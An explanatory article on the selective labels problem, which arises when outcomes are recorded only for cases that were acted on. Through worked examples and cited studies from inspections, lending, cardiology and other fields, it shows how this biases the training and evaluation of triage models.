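# Selective labels: judging a prioritisation model when outcomes are known only for the cases acted on

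## Prioritisation models and the outcomes that go unrecorded

A prioritisation model, or triage model, is a statistical model that scores the cases in a queue so that an organisation with too few staff to handle them all can act on the highest-scoring ones. The cases may be tax returns, complaints about unsafe workplaces, patients with chest pain or messages that a filter has flagged. People who build or judge these models face the problem of selective labels, which is that the organisation learns the outcome of a case only if someone acts on it, and staff do not choose those cases at random. A new model that ranks the queue differently will place some cases near the top that nobody looked into, and these have no recorded outcome to check the ranking against.

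A prioritisation model takes in features of each case, meaning the facts on file before anyone acts. For a workplace, these might be its industry, size and past violations, and the wording of the complaint. The model outputs a number, usually an estimate of the probability that the case has the problem the organisation is looking for. Staff sort the queue by that number and work down until their time runs out. If they can handle 200 cases, they handle the 200 with the highest scores, however high or low those scores are that month. Almost any kind of model can produce the score. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, mention everything from a plain regression to a large language model trained on text.

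### Four queues

In an emergency department, doctors decide which patients with a suspected heart attack should have coronary angiography, an invasive examination of the arteries that feed the heart. A model that reads the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, could help them choose. But as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) explain in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, only angiography can establish whether an artery needs treatment, and most patients never have it. One of their two datasets, from a hospital in Chongqing, covers 18,909 patients, all of whom had angiography, so it includes none of the patients whom doctors decided not to send for the procedure.

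Lenders also lack outcomes for some cases, but theirs are the applicants who looked riskiest, whereas the hospital's are the patients who looked well. A bank scores applicants for their chance of default, lends to those who look safe, and sees repayment only among the people it accepted. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) starts from this problem.

Hotlines are a third case. Child welfare agencies receive more calls than they can investigate, and a call that the screener sets aside usually goes without the finding that an investigation would produce. Liu, Raji and colleagues count child welfare among the public services that regularly use predictions from data to help sort cases. The volumes can be very large. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* states that the company alone sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the CyberTipline, the American hotline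 for the sexual exploitation of children.

OpenAI also has a queue, made up of conversations with ChatGPT. Automated systems flag accounts and conversations that may point to violence, and trained staff assess them in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The reviewers dismiss some cases, ban some users and pass a limited subset on for deeper investigation. When a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. A very small team faces millions of messages and is falling behind, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states that staff "may review" flagged content, so some of it may go unread. The company made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but did not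 give the number of conversations they came from, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Even with that number, an outsider could not work out how many dangerous conversations the process missed, because no reviewer has judged whether the unread ones were dangerous.

### The definition, in symbols

Four symbols are enough to state the problem. X stands for the features of a case. D stands for the revealing decision, the one after which somebody records an outcome: D = 1 if the organisation inspects, tests, lends or investigates, and D = 0 if it does not. Y* is the true outcome, equal to 1 if the case has the problem and 0 if it does not. The asterisk marks it as a fact about the case, there whether or not anyone finds it out. Y is the recorded outcome, and

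Y = D × Y*.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) write the problem this way in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, except that they use Z to indicate whether an outcome is recorded.

Because of the multiplication, Y is 1 only when an inspector visits a site and finds a violation. Y is 0 when an inspector visits and finds nothing, but also when no inspector goes, whatever is happening at the site. An analyst has to check D to tell these two cases apart. A database that stores "no violation found" for every site without a visit wrongly records unknown outcomes as inspection results.

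In machine learning, a model's label is the outcome it learns to predict. Labels are selective when an organisation has them only for cases with D = 1 and past decision-makers did not set D at random. The second condition matters because, if the regulator had chosen sites to inspect at random, those sites would differ from the rest only by chance, and their violation rate would be a fair estimate for the whole queue. In practice, decision-makers pick the cases that worry them, based partly on X and partly on things that are not in the file. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who turns down an applicant because of a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt, although the applicant had passed the scoring model, which had no field for such judgments. Unrecorded information is information like this, which influences the decision and is relevant to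 the outcome but is missing from the data.

One identity shows where the hole lies. For cases with features X, the probability of a problem is an average over those that someone acted on and those that nobody did:

P(Y* = 1 | X) = P(D = 1 | X) × P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X) × P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 0).

An analyst with complete files can estimate three of the four terms on the right: how often staff acted on such cases, how often they did not, and how often they found the problem when they acted. The fourth, the rate of problems among similar cases left alone, is not in the data. Schubert and colleagues make the same distinction in their heart study. A flexible model trained on tested patients comes to estimate P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1), but its usefulness for untested patients depends on P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 0).

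A model can also make the decision that determines whether an outcome is observed. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker computes a score from X and sees the outcome only when the score reaches a threshold, so an earlier model determines which labels its successor can learn from. This is in one respect easier to deal with than human decisions, because an analyst who has the earlier model's inputs and threshold knows exactly why each case has or lacks a label. People's reasons are harder to recover. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes "intangibles" that enter human decisions but are not recorded in the data.

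### From biopsies to bail

Medical researchers met the problem first. To measure how accurate a cheap test is, they compare its results with those of a definitive one, such as a biopsy. But doctors mainly send patients who test positive on the cheap test for the biopsy, so many people whom it wrongly cleared never enter the comparison, and the test seems to miss less disease than it does. Ransohoff and Feinstein described the effect in 1978, and in 1983 Begg and Greenes, who called it verification bias, published a correction. They took the rate of disease among biopsied patients with a positive result and applied it to all patients with a positive result, and did the same for the negatives. This works if the cheap test alone decides who gets the definitive one. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a review in a medical journal, explains that it can fail if doctors also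 act on other things they know about the patient. Lenders, meanwhile, had a similar problem with rejected applicants, and called guessing how those people would have repaid "reject inference". Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*, reviewed the methods and concluded that the distribution of the rejected applicants is no help without additional assumptions. A bank may know the age, income and debts of everyone it turned away, but it can't tell from those alone whether they would have repaid.

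The name "selective labels" comes from a computer science study of bail. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) asked whether an algorithm could predict better than judges which defendants would fail to return to court. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the outcome exists only for the people whom judges released. They proposed a way round this that relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. The name caught on, though much of the thinking was older. Economists had worked on samples distorted by selection since at least the 1970s, and Liu, Molinari and Velez trace the problem to papers by Heckman in 1979 and Manski in 1989. The 2017 study drew attention to the practical task of comparing an algorithm with the people whose decisions had produced the data.

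### A regulator with 1,000 reports

An imaginary workplace regulator receives 1,000 reports a month and can inspect 200 sites. Experienced staff read the reports and choose the 200, and in one month the inspectors find violations at 60 of them. The regulator's analysts have built a new model and want to know whether it should choose the sites instead.

The model needs only the features of each report, so the analysts can run it afterwards on that month's 1,000 reports and see which 200 it ranks highest. D'Amour calls this backtesting and notes that it is possible for an algorithm but not for a person, because nobody can rerun last month with the same officer deciding afresh. The two lists of 200 share 120 reports.

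| Group of reports | Number | Current practice | New model | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 120 | Inspect | Inspect | 48 |
| Dropped cases | 80 | Inspect | Leave alone | 12 |
| Newly chosen cases | 80 | Leave alone | Inspect | Unknown |
| On neither list | 720 | Leave alone | Leave alone | Unknown |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that an inspector who visits a site always finds a violation if there is one, and that every violation matters equally.

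Two measures describe how well a list of 200 performs. The hit rate, usually called precision in machine learning, is the share of acted-on cases in which staff find the problem they are looking for. Current practice has a hit rate of 30% (60 out of 200), with 40% on the 120 shared reports (48 out of 120) and 15% on the 80 dropped ones (12 out of 80). Recall is the share of all the problems in the queue that staff find by acting on the list. For current practice, it is 60 divided by the number of violations among all 1,000 sites. Selective labels prevent the regulator from calculating this, because nobody visited the other 800 sites and the total number of violations is therefore unknown.

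Hit rate and recall are easy to compute when everyone's outcome is recorded. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* reports both for a model that ranks students by their risk of withdrawing from a course. The test set held 4,359 students, and the figures imply that about 1,140 of them withdrew. If tutors contacted the top 10% of the ranking, or 435 students, the hit rate would be 83% and the recall 32%. If they contacted the top 30%, the hit rate would fall to 55% and recall would rise to 63%, because a longer list includes more lower-risk students but misses fewer of those who withdraw. The researchers could calculate all these figures because a university records withdrawals whether or not a tutor contacts the student.

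The regulator can compare the two lists without knowing the total number of violations among the 1,000 reports. Both lists contain 200 reports from the same 1,000, so whichever contains more violations has both the higher hit rate and the higher recall. The regulator therefore only needs to know whether inspections guided by the new model would have found more than 60 violations.

The 48 violations on the shared reports count for both sides, so the whole difference comes from swapping 80 reports for 80 others. If V is the number of violations among the newly chosen reports, the model's list contains 48 + V violations, which is more than 60 only if V is more than 12. The regulator gives up 80 inspections with a known hit rate of 15% for 80 with an unknown one. D'Amour encountered the same asymmetry as a graduate student, when advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment data could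 be used to check who had been right when the algorithm was stricter than the loan officers, but there was no such data for applicants the officers had refused and the algorithm would have accepted.

Thirteen violations in 80 sites may seem an easy requirement to meet, because the model ranks these reports in its top fifth, and inspectors found violations at two in five of the top-fifth sites they visited. But experienced staff saw the same 80 reports and chose none of them for inspection. They may have misjudged the reports, or they may have known something that is not in the file, for instance that the caller had a grudge against the owner, or that a colleague had visited the week before and found the site in order.

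## Which outcome is missing: what acting reveals and what acting changes

The regulator in the example is looking for violations. An inspection in the afternoon may reveal that a site broke the rules that morning, but it does not change whether the violation happened. If the regulator instead wants fewer people to be hurt over the following year, the visit can change the outcome, because an inspector who makes the owner fit a guard to a saw may prevent an injury. Doctors choosing patients for treatment are in the same position, since treatment may save a patient who would otherwise have died.

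### Two outcomes for each case

Statisticians deal with this by defining two outcomes for each case. Y(1) is what would happen if the organisation acted on the case, and Y(0) is what would happen if it left the case alone. The organisation can do only one of these, so it never observes the other outcome, which is called the counterfactual outcome.

When acting only reveals, Y(1) and Y(0) are equal, and both are the true outcome Y*. One fact is missing, and only for the cases left alone. When acting changes what happens, the two can differ, and the gap between them is the effect of acting. Even an organisation that records an outcome for every single case then has only

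Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0),

which is Y(1) for the cases it acted on and Y(0) for the rest. It never learns how the cases it acted on would have turned out without its help, or how the others would have turned out with it.

| Decision | Record if taken | Record if not taken | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect a site for violations | Violation or none | Nothing | Violations at sites left alone |
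| Grant a loan | Repaid or not | Nothing | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Send a student a reminder | Filed or not, with reminder | Filed or not, without reminder | The other outcome, for every student |
| Withdraw life support | Death | Recovered or not | Whether the patient would have recovered |

Bail resembles lending, except that jail also prevents the outcome the court is worried about.

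An organisation must also decide which of the two outcomes its model should predict. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that a bank needs Y(1), repayment if it lends, whereas a school looking for pupils who will fail without tutoring needs Y(0). A model trained on whichever outcomes were recorded may predict neither. Suppose that tutors have been helping the weakest pupils for years and that many of these pupils now pass. A model trained on their results would give low risk scores to the pupils who most need a tutor. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that such models underestimate the risk of high-risk people who would respond well to help.

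### Highest risk and greatest benefit

Suppose the regulator follows the 80 dropped sites and the 80 newly chosen sites for a year after the inspections and counts serious injuries. Employers report these injuries whether or not an inspector came. The numbers below are invented, and the regulator could see only the two marked as recorded.

| Group of 80 sites | Injuries if left alone, Y(0) | Injuries if inspected, Y(1) | Injuries prevented by inspecting |
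|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped cases | 20 (unseen) | 12 (recorded) | 8 |
| Newly chosen cases | 32 (recorded) | 28 (unseen) | 4 |

The newly chosen sites are more dangerous, so a model that ranks by risk correctly puts them higher. But inspecting them prevents half as many injuries as inspecting the dropped sites. Perhaps their injuries come from old machinery that an inspector cannot get replaced, while the dropped sites have blocked exits and missing guards that owners fix within days. The 160 sites have 12 + 32 = 44 injuries under current practice and would have 20 + 28 = 48 under the new model, an increase of four. This could happen even if the new model's inspections found more violations.

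The recorded numbers also exaggerate the difference in risk. With 32 injuries against 12, the newly chosen sites look nearly three times as dangerous as the dropped ones, but the true ratio is 32 to 20, because inspections had already reduced injuries at the dropped sites. When only violations mattered, the regulator knew all it needed to about the dropped sites. When injuries matter, it is missing a number for those sites too, namely how many injuries they would have had without inspections.

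Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit put cases in the same order if acting removes the danger completely, because Y(1) is then zero and the harm prevented equals Y(0). The orders also match if acting removes the same share of the danger in every case. Liu and colleagues use the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it doesn't affect the weather and reliably keeps off the rain, so that person needs only a forecast. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know whether the patient would do better with it than without it, which a forecast of how ill the patient will become doesn't show.

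### Reminders for students, inspections for workplaces

How closely risk tracks benefit varies between queues, and the most dependable way to measure it is to assign the action at random. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) uses data from two such experiments at community colleges of the City University of New York. Students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the priority deadline. In 2017 the experimenters randomly assigned half of 25,167 students to receive a series of texts and emails with reminders and practical tips, while the other half got only the college's usual emails. The reminders raised on-time filing from 37% to 43%. A second round in 2018, with 40,638 students, raised it from 38% to 50%.

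The researchers then asked which students the colleges should have reminded in 2017 if they could have reminded only half. They trained one model on the students without reminders to predict Y(0), whether a student would file unprompted. They trained another on both groups to estimate the reminders' effect, Y(1) − Y(0), for students with given features. They could score a targeting rule without sending new messages because the reminders had been assigned at random. About half of the students a rule would have picked had received reminders, and about half of those it would have skipped had not. The filing rates of these two groups, suitably weighted, show what the rule would have achieved. Each student's score came from models trained on other students, so overfitting could not inflate a rule's result.

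Reminding a random half of the students would have captured half of the total gain. Reminding the half least likely to file on their own, who seemed to need reminders most, would have done worse. It would have raised filing only from 36.5% to about 38.5%, less than a third of the gain. Reminding the half with the highest estimated effect would have captured about 68% of the gain.

The best rule captured about 75%, and it gave priority to students with a middling chance of filing. It assumed that a reminder shifts every student's log-odds of filing by the same amount. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of filing divided by the chance of not filing.) A shift of 0.3 raises a 50% chance to about 57%, but a 5% chance to only just under 7%. A text message can tip a student who was already close to filing but does little for one who was far from it, and Athey and colleagues found smaller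 effects among those who had already dropped out.

The colleges never sent reminders by any of these rules, but random assignment makes the comparison between rules trustworthy for these students. The finding that low-probability students respond least may not carry over to other interventions, since a personal adviser might influence students whom a text message does not.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, got a different result from real workplace inspections. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to draw up yearly lists of workplaces with high injury rates. When a local office could not visit every site on its list, software picked the ones to inspect at random. The researchers used this random selection to measure the effect of inspections. Their sample contains 16,141 entries from the lists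 of 2001 to 2010, 6,977 of which the software had assigned to inspection. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Injury figures came from a survey of employers that included uninspected sites, so the researchers could see Y(0) at those sites.

They then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections. Inspecting the sites with the highest predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many injuries as OSHA did, and inspecting those with the highest estimated effect would have prevented 2.2 times as many. Choosing sites by their average injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many, so most of the improvement was available without machine learning. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes these three figures from the study.

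The difference between 2.1 and 2.2 is too small to show which ranking is better. When Johnson and colleagues looked at the 2007–2010 lists alone, the order was reversed. Assigning an inspection prevented roughly 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year at the sites with the highest predicted injuries and 0.6 to 0.7 at the sites with the highest estimated effect, with standard errors of around 0.3.

The two studies agree that the goal is to act where it helps most, but they differ on how well risk identifies those cases. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the inspection researchers argue that an agency should in theory go where inspections reduce injuries most, which may not be where the injury records are worst. In their data, targeting by risk happened to work nearly as well. A plausible reason is that inspections cut injuries by a similar proportion everywhere.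 If the cut is about 9%, an inspection prevents 3.6 injuries at a site that would have had 40 and 0.9 at a site that would have had 10, so the riskiest sites gain most. Reminders did not follow this pattern, and neither did an American scheme that required unemployed people to attend job services if a model predicted a long spell on benefits. Liu and colleagues report that in a study of that scheme, the predicted length of the spell was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

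There are still reasons to rank by risk. One is moral, since an agency may want to help the people who are worst off even if others would gain more from the same help. Another is that effects are much harder than risk to estimate and check. Johnson and colleagues compared their predictions of Y(0) with later injuries at uninspected sites, and the predictions did well. They could not check the estimated effect at a particular site this way, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same site.

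### Expert guesses for coma patients

After a cardiac arrest, many patients lie in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they stop, the patient dies, and no later test can show whether he or she would have recovered with continued treatment, which is the outcome that matters.

The gap is easy to overlook because the hospital's records show that these patients died. If an analyst enters every such death as "did not recover", the model will mostly learn to predict when doctors withdrew treatment in the past. If doctors then rely on its low scores to withdraw treatment, the resulting deaths will make the model look accurate.

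Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients from one American hospital. The outcome was clear for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 recovered and 342 did not. The other 1,429 had no usable outcome, either because staff had withdrawn life support (867 patients) or because another fatal event, such as organ failure or a second cardiac arrest, had cut treatment short (562 patients).

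An earlier clinical study had asked experts to fill this gap. Three to five experts read an anonymised summary of each patient's case and judged how likely the patient would have been to regain consciousness and leave hospital alive if treatment had continued. They answered on a seven-point scale: zero, up to 1%, up to 5%, up to 10%, up to 25%, up to 50%, and more than 50%. Shen and colleagues turned each answer into a number, normally the top of its range, and averaged the numbers for each patient. For example, ratings of "up to 1%", "up to 1%" and "up to 10%" give (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.04, or a 4% chance of recovery.

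The experts often disagreed about whether a patient's chance of recovery was above 1%, which doctors treat as an important threshold. For 686 of the 1,429 patients, at least one expert put the chance at or below 1% while another put it above.

The researchers then evaluated models on the two groups of patients separately. For patients with clear outcomes, they used two standard measures, the AUROC and the Brier score. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who recovered a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. For patients without clear outcomes, they measured the average gap between the model's prediction and the average of the experts' guesses.

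| Model | AUROC, clear outcomes | Brier score, clear outcomes | Average gap from experts, unclear outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on expert guesses | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Heavy weight on expert guesses | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models had similar AUROCs. But for the patients whose outcomes were missing, the model trained on clear outcomes differed from the experts by 41 percentage points on average, generally because it predicted a better chance of recovery. Most of the patients in its training data had recovered. The heavily weighted model nearly matched the experts, but its probabilities for patients with known outcomes were poor. Its Brier score for them was 0.407, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every patient a 50% chance.

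A model's closeness to the experts is weak evidence that it is right. The experts belong to the profession whose pessimism may have led to the withdrawals, and Shen and colleagues warn against treating their guesses as the truth. Most of the ratings were also very low, so a model can score well by making low predictions for everyone. Shen and colleagues trained a standard tree-based model on the assumption that every patient with an unclear outcome had no chance. Its average gap from the experts' ratings was 0.140, slightly smaller than the 0.164 for the same kind of model trained on the experts' own averages. The guesses can still reveal disagreement about the patients for whom a prediction matters most, which the usual measures don't show.

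### Proxy labels and noisy labels

Sometimes the outcome recorded for everyone is a proxy label, a fact that stands in for the outcome of interest. Courts that want to know who will commit another crime have data on who was arrested again, and hospitals that want to know who most needs care have data on how much each patient's care cost.

A proxy does harm when it differs systematically from the truth. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose where people live has little effect on whether they offend. The person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record, and is therefore less likely to offend in future.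 But that person is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime, and a test against arrest records would show only the improvement.

Random errors in the labels are less of a problem. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the recorded label differs from the truth only by independent random error, extra information will in general improve predictions of the truth as well. Suppose the regulator's inspectors overlook one violation in ten, at random, wherever they go. About a tenth of the violations on every list then go unrecorded, and with enough inspections the better list still scores higher.

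Now suppose that inspectors miss a third of the violations at large plants and none at small workshops. If the 80 newly chosen sites are all large plants with 18 violations between them, inspectors will find 12. They also found 12 at the dropped sites. If those were all small workshops, the two lists will look equally good even though the new one contains six more violations.

Criminal justice data can have both faults, because new arrests are recorded only for people who were free to be arrested, and an arrest is not the same as an offence. To help tell the faults apart, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment, devised by other researchers, in which one imagines a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and asks what would still be wrong. If the regulator inspected all 1,000 sites, it would solve the problem of selective labels, but its inspectors would still miss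 a third of the violations at large plants.

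## How training and scoring on recorded outcomes mislead

The regulator's analysts want a hit rate for the new model, but 80 of the 200 reports on its list have no recorded outcome. One analyst drops those 80 and counts 48 violations among the 120 reports that inspectors followed up. That is a hit rate of 40%, against 30% for current practice, so the model looks a third better. A colleague uses the same month's records but searches for violations among all 200 reports. She also finds 48, divides by 200 and gets a hit rate of 24%, so the model looks a fifth worse than current practice.

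The two hit rates differ because each depends on an unstated assumption about V, the unknown number of violations among the 80 newly chosen reports. Dropping these reports amounts to assuming that violations are as common among them as among the shared ones, which makes V equal to 32 and the hit rate 40%. Dividing the known violations by all 200 reports assumes that V is 0, which gives 24%. The model beats current practice only if V is more than 12, so the assumed value determines whether the model appears better. The true hit rate may lie between 24% and 40%, or above 40%.

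Both shortcuts misjudge lists whose quality is obvious. Suppose the regulator draws 200 of the 1,000 reports by lottery. Staff will also have chosen about 40 of them, and about 12 of those 40 will have led to violations. If the analyst drops the rest, the lottery has a hit rate of 30%, the same as the experienced staff, because only cases the staff picked remain. Now suppose a perfect model lists 200 sites, all of them breaking the rules. At most 60 can have a violation on record, so if the analyst counts the others as negatives, neither this model nor any other list of 200 can beat the staff's 30%.

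### Recall and specificity

Specificity, the counterpart to recall (which doctors call sensitivity), is the share of cases without the problem that stay off the list. An analyst can easily calculate both for the 200 inspected sites and mistake the results for figures covering the whole queue. To see how wrong these figures could be, suppose that 15% of the 800 uninspected sites had violations, the same rate that inspectors found at the dropped sites.

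| | Inspected sites with a violation | Inspected sites without | All sites with a violation | All sites without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model would inspect | 48 | 72 | 60 | 140 |
| Model would leave alone | 12 | 68 | 120 | 680 |

On the inspected sites, the model's recall is 48 out of 60, or 80%, but across all 1,000 sites it is 60 out of 180, or 33%. Specificity is lower on the inspected sites, at 68 out of 140 (49%), than across all sites, at 680 out of 820 (83%).

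Scoring the model only on inspected sites creates the same verification bias found in studies of medical tests. Inspectors visited 60% of the sites on the model's list but only 10% of the others. Most of the violations the model would miss are at sites nobody inspected, so measured recall is too high. Most of the sites without violations that the model would correctly leave off its list are also missing from the data, so measured specificity is too low. Both errors would reverse if inspectors had mainly visited sites the model ranks low.

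Scoring on recorded outcomes can badly distort a comparison. If 15% of uninspected sites are in violation, V is 12, and the model and current practice perform identically, each finding 60 violations and wasting 140 visits. But staff chose all 200 inspected sites, so on those sites current practice has a recall of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

When a needle sample from a thyroid lump is inconclusive, a molecular test can help doctors decide whether to operate, but only surgery settles whether the lump is cancerous. *Deep-Learning Algorithm for Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules* (Yang, Ashton and colleagues, 2026) examined records in which 111 of 112 lumps with a positive molecular test had a surgical diagnosis, but only 55 of 292 with a negative one did. Among the diagnosed lumps, the test caught 81% of the cancers and had a specificity of 38%. If cancer was as common in the other test-negative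 lumps as in the 55, the study's counts imply that the test caught only 45% of the cancers and had a specificity of about 76%. Both of these estimates may be too low, because surgeons presumably operated on the test-negative lumps that worried them most, and cancer may have been less common in the rest.

### Hit rate, AUROC and calibration

The hit rate is easier to get right, because it depends only on the cases the model flags. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) considers algorithms that search health records for patients with a particular condition. If doctors read the chart of every patient the algorithm flags, the hit rate is exact, however few other charts they read. Recall and specificity still depend on the unread charts.

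Checking only some of the flagged cases gives a fair estimate of the hit rate if those cases are typical of all the flagged ones. The regulator's 120 shared reports are unlikely to be typical, because experienced staff chose them over the other 80. When staff choose the likeliest cases, the estimate tends to be too high.

A lender selects in the opposite direction, so its records leave out the model's mistakes. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that trained each new scoring model on the borrowers its earlier models had accepted. In a test on past borrowers, the applicants the latest model accepted appeared to have a default rate of about 1.4%. The rate was about 21% when the model chose from new applicants whom no earlier model had screened.

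The effect on the other metrics depends on which outcomes are missing. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 patients and a model whose predictions equalled each patient's true probability of disease. They then hid some outcomes in five ways and recalculated the metrics from the rest. In the table, "hard" cases have a predicted probability near 50%, and "easy" cases have one near 0% or 100%.

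| Outcomes on record | Recall and specificity | Hit rate | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's (the truth) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Perfect |
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Looks perfect |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Looks perfect |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | Looks perfect |
| All healthy patients, half of the sick | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 | Seems to overstate risk |
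| All sick patients, half of the healthy | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Seems to understate risk |

When the recorded features determine whose outcome is known, as with the hard and easy cases, AUROC can be much too high or too low, but calibration is unaffected. (A model is well calibrated if, among the cases it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the problem.) Patients with the same features have the same risk whether or not anyone tested them, so the average outcome at each predicted risk does not change. The reverse happens when the outcome itself influences whose outcome is known. For example, if half of the sick patients are removed at random, the rest still rank the same way against the healthy ones, so AUROC stays about the same, but the disease rate falls at every level of predicted risk.

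Real decisions mix these patterns. Staff choose cases partly by recorded features and partly by unrecorded hints about the outcome, so every column can be wrong at once.

AUROC can also make a new model look better than the people or model that made the original choices, even when the two are equally good. Fertility clinics, for example, learn whether an embryo would lead to a pregnancy only if they transfer it. In *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, Kragh and Karstoft (2021) simulated 1,000 embryos and two scoring methods, each with an AUROC of 0.76. A simulated clinic transferred every embryo that one of the methods scored above 0.5. On the transferred embryos alone, that method's AUROC fell to 0.59, while the other's was 0.74.

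The method used to make the decisions looks worse because the embryos it rated poor are missing from the data, so its AUROC depends on how well it ranks the ones it rated good. The new method is still tested on embryos it rates poor as well as ones it rates good. Its advantage shrinks as the two methods become more alike: its AUROC was 0.74 when its scores had a correlation of 0.25 with the clinic's, but 0.61 when the correlation was 0.95. Kragh and Karstoft list 13 studies of AI for embryo selection and cite eight of them for comparing a model with human embryologists on past data without mentioning this bias. Three of the eight claimed a statistically significant advantage for the model.

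In the simulation by Corbin and colleagues, the selected records made a correct model look wrong. More often, analysts train a model on selected records and then check its calibration on more records selected in the same way. Such a model can look perfectly calibrated and still be wrong about people who were not selected. If doctors test the patients who seem ill to them, the model will tend to overstate the risk of untested patients. If a loan officer turns people down for reasons that are not in the file, the model will tend to understate the risk of the people refused.

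### Training on the cases someone chose

A model trained on the cases staff acted on learns the rate of problems among those cases. How much harm this does depends on what staff used to choose them. If they relied only on recorded features, cases with the same features have the same rate of problems whether or not staff acted on them, so the model learns the correct rate wherever it has enough examples.

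The lender in the study by Kozodoi and colleagues came close to this, because software made its lending decisions. It had also approved some loans at random, so the researchers could test models on borrowers who represented all applicants. A model trained only on accepted applicants had an AUROC of 0.798 on that test, and the best correction they tried raised it only to 0.817. Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.668, the worst result of the ten methods they compared. The lender had accepted only 20% to 40% of applicants, and evidently many of the others would have repaid. Scoring was a bigger problem than training here, because AUROC estimates based on accepted borrowers typically missed the true value by about 0.12.

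Doctors rely on much more than the ECG when choosing patients for a heart procedure, and selective labels can severely damage training in this setting. Schubert and colleagues used records from the emergency department of an American hospital. In 2,437 visits, the patient had cardiac catheterisation, which is used to examine the arteries, within ten days. In 65,854 visits, the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Doctors opened or bypassed a blocked artery after 796 of the catheterisations, about a third. The researchers took three models that had learned general patterns from large collections of ECGs and trained them further to predict which catheterised patients would need this treatment.

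The untested patients had no such result, so the researchers checked whether they had a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack or death, within 30 days. This happened after 12.7% of the visits. Patients whose blocked arteries go unnoticed are more likely to have such an event, so a useful model should give them higher scores.

To test whether the choice of training outcome mattered, they also trained models on the Chongqing patients, all of whom had undergone angiography, using a different diagnosis as the outcome for each model. They then applied these models to the American patients.

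| Training outcome | AUROC for artery treatment, tested patients | AUROC for cardiac events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Artery treatment (ST-MEM model) | 0.770 | 0.478 |
| Artery treatment (ECGFounder model) | 0.745 | 0.422 |
| Artery treatment (ECGFlow model) | 0.740 | 0.381 |
| Heart attack from a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern | 0.638 | 0.693 |
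| Heart attack without that pattern | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| Any heart attack or unstable angina | 0.687 | 0.517 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the model tends to rank patients with the outcome below those without it. All three models trained on artery treatment did well among the tested patients but scored below 0.5 among the untested. A hospital that checked them only against its catheterisation records would have missed this failure.

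A cardiac event within 30 days is not the same as a blocked artery, so the two columns measure different things. Some of the untested patients who died may have been too ill for the procedure or died of something else. But the models trained on heart attacks scored between 0.68 and 0.71 in the same evaluation, so an ECG does contain useful information about who will have an event. Those models had also learned only from patients whom doctors had selected for angiography, so selection alone does not reverse a ranking.

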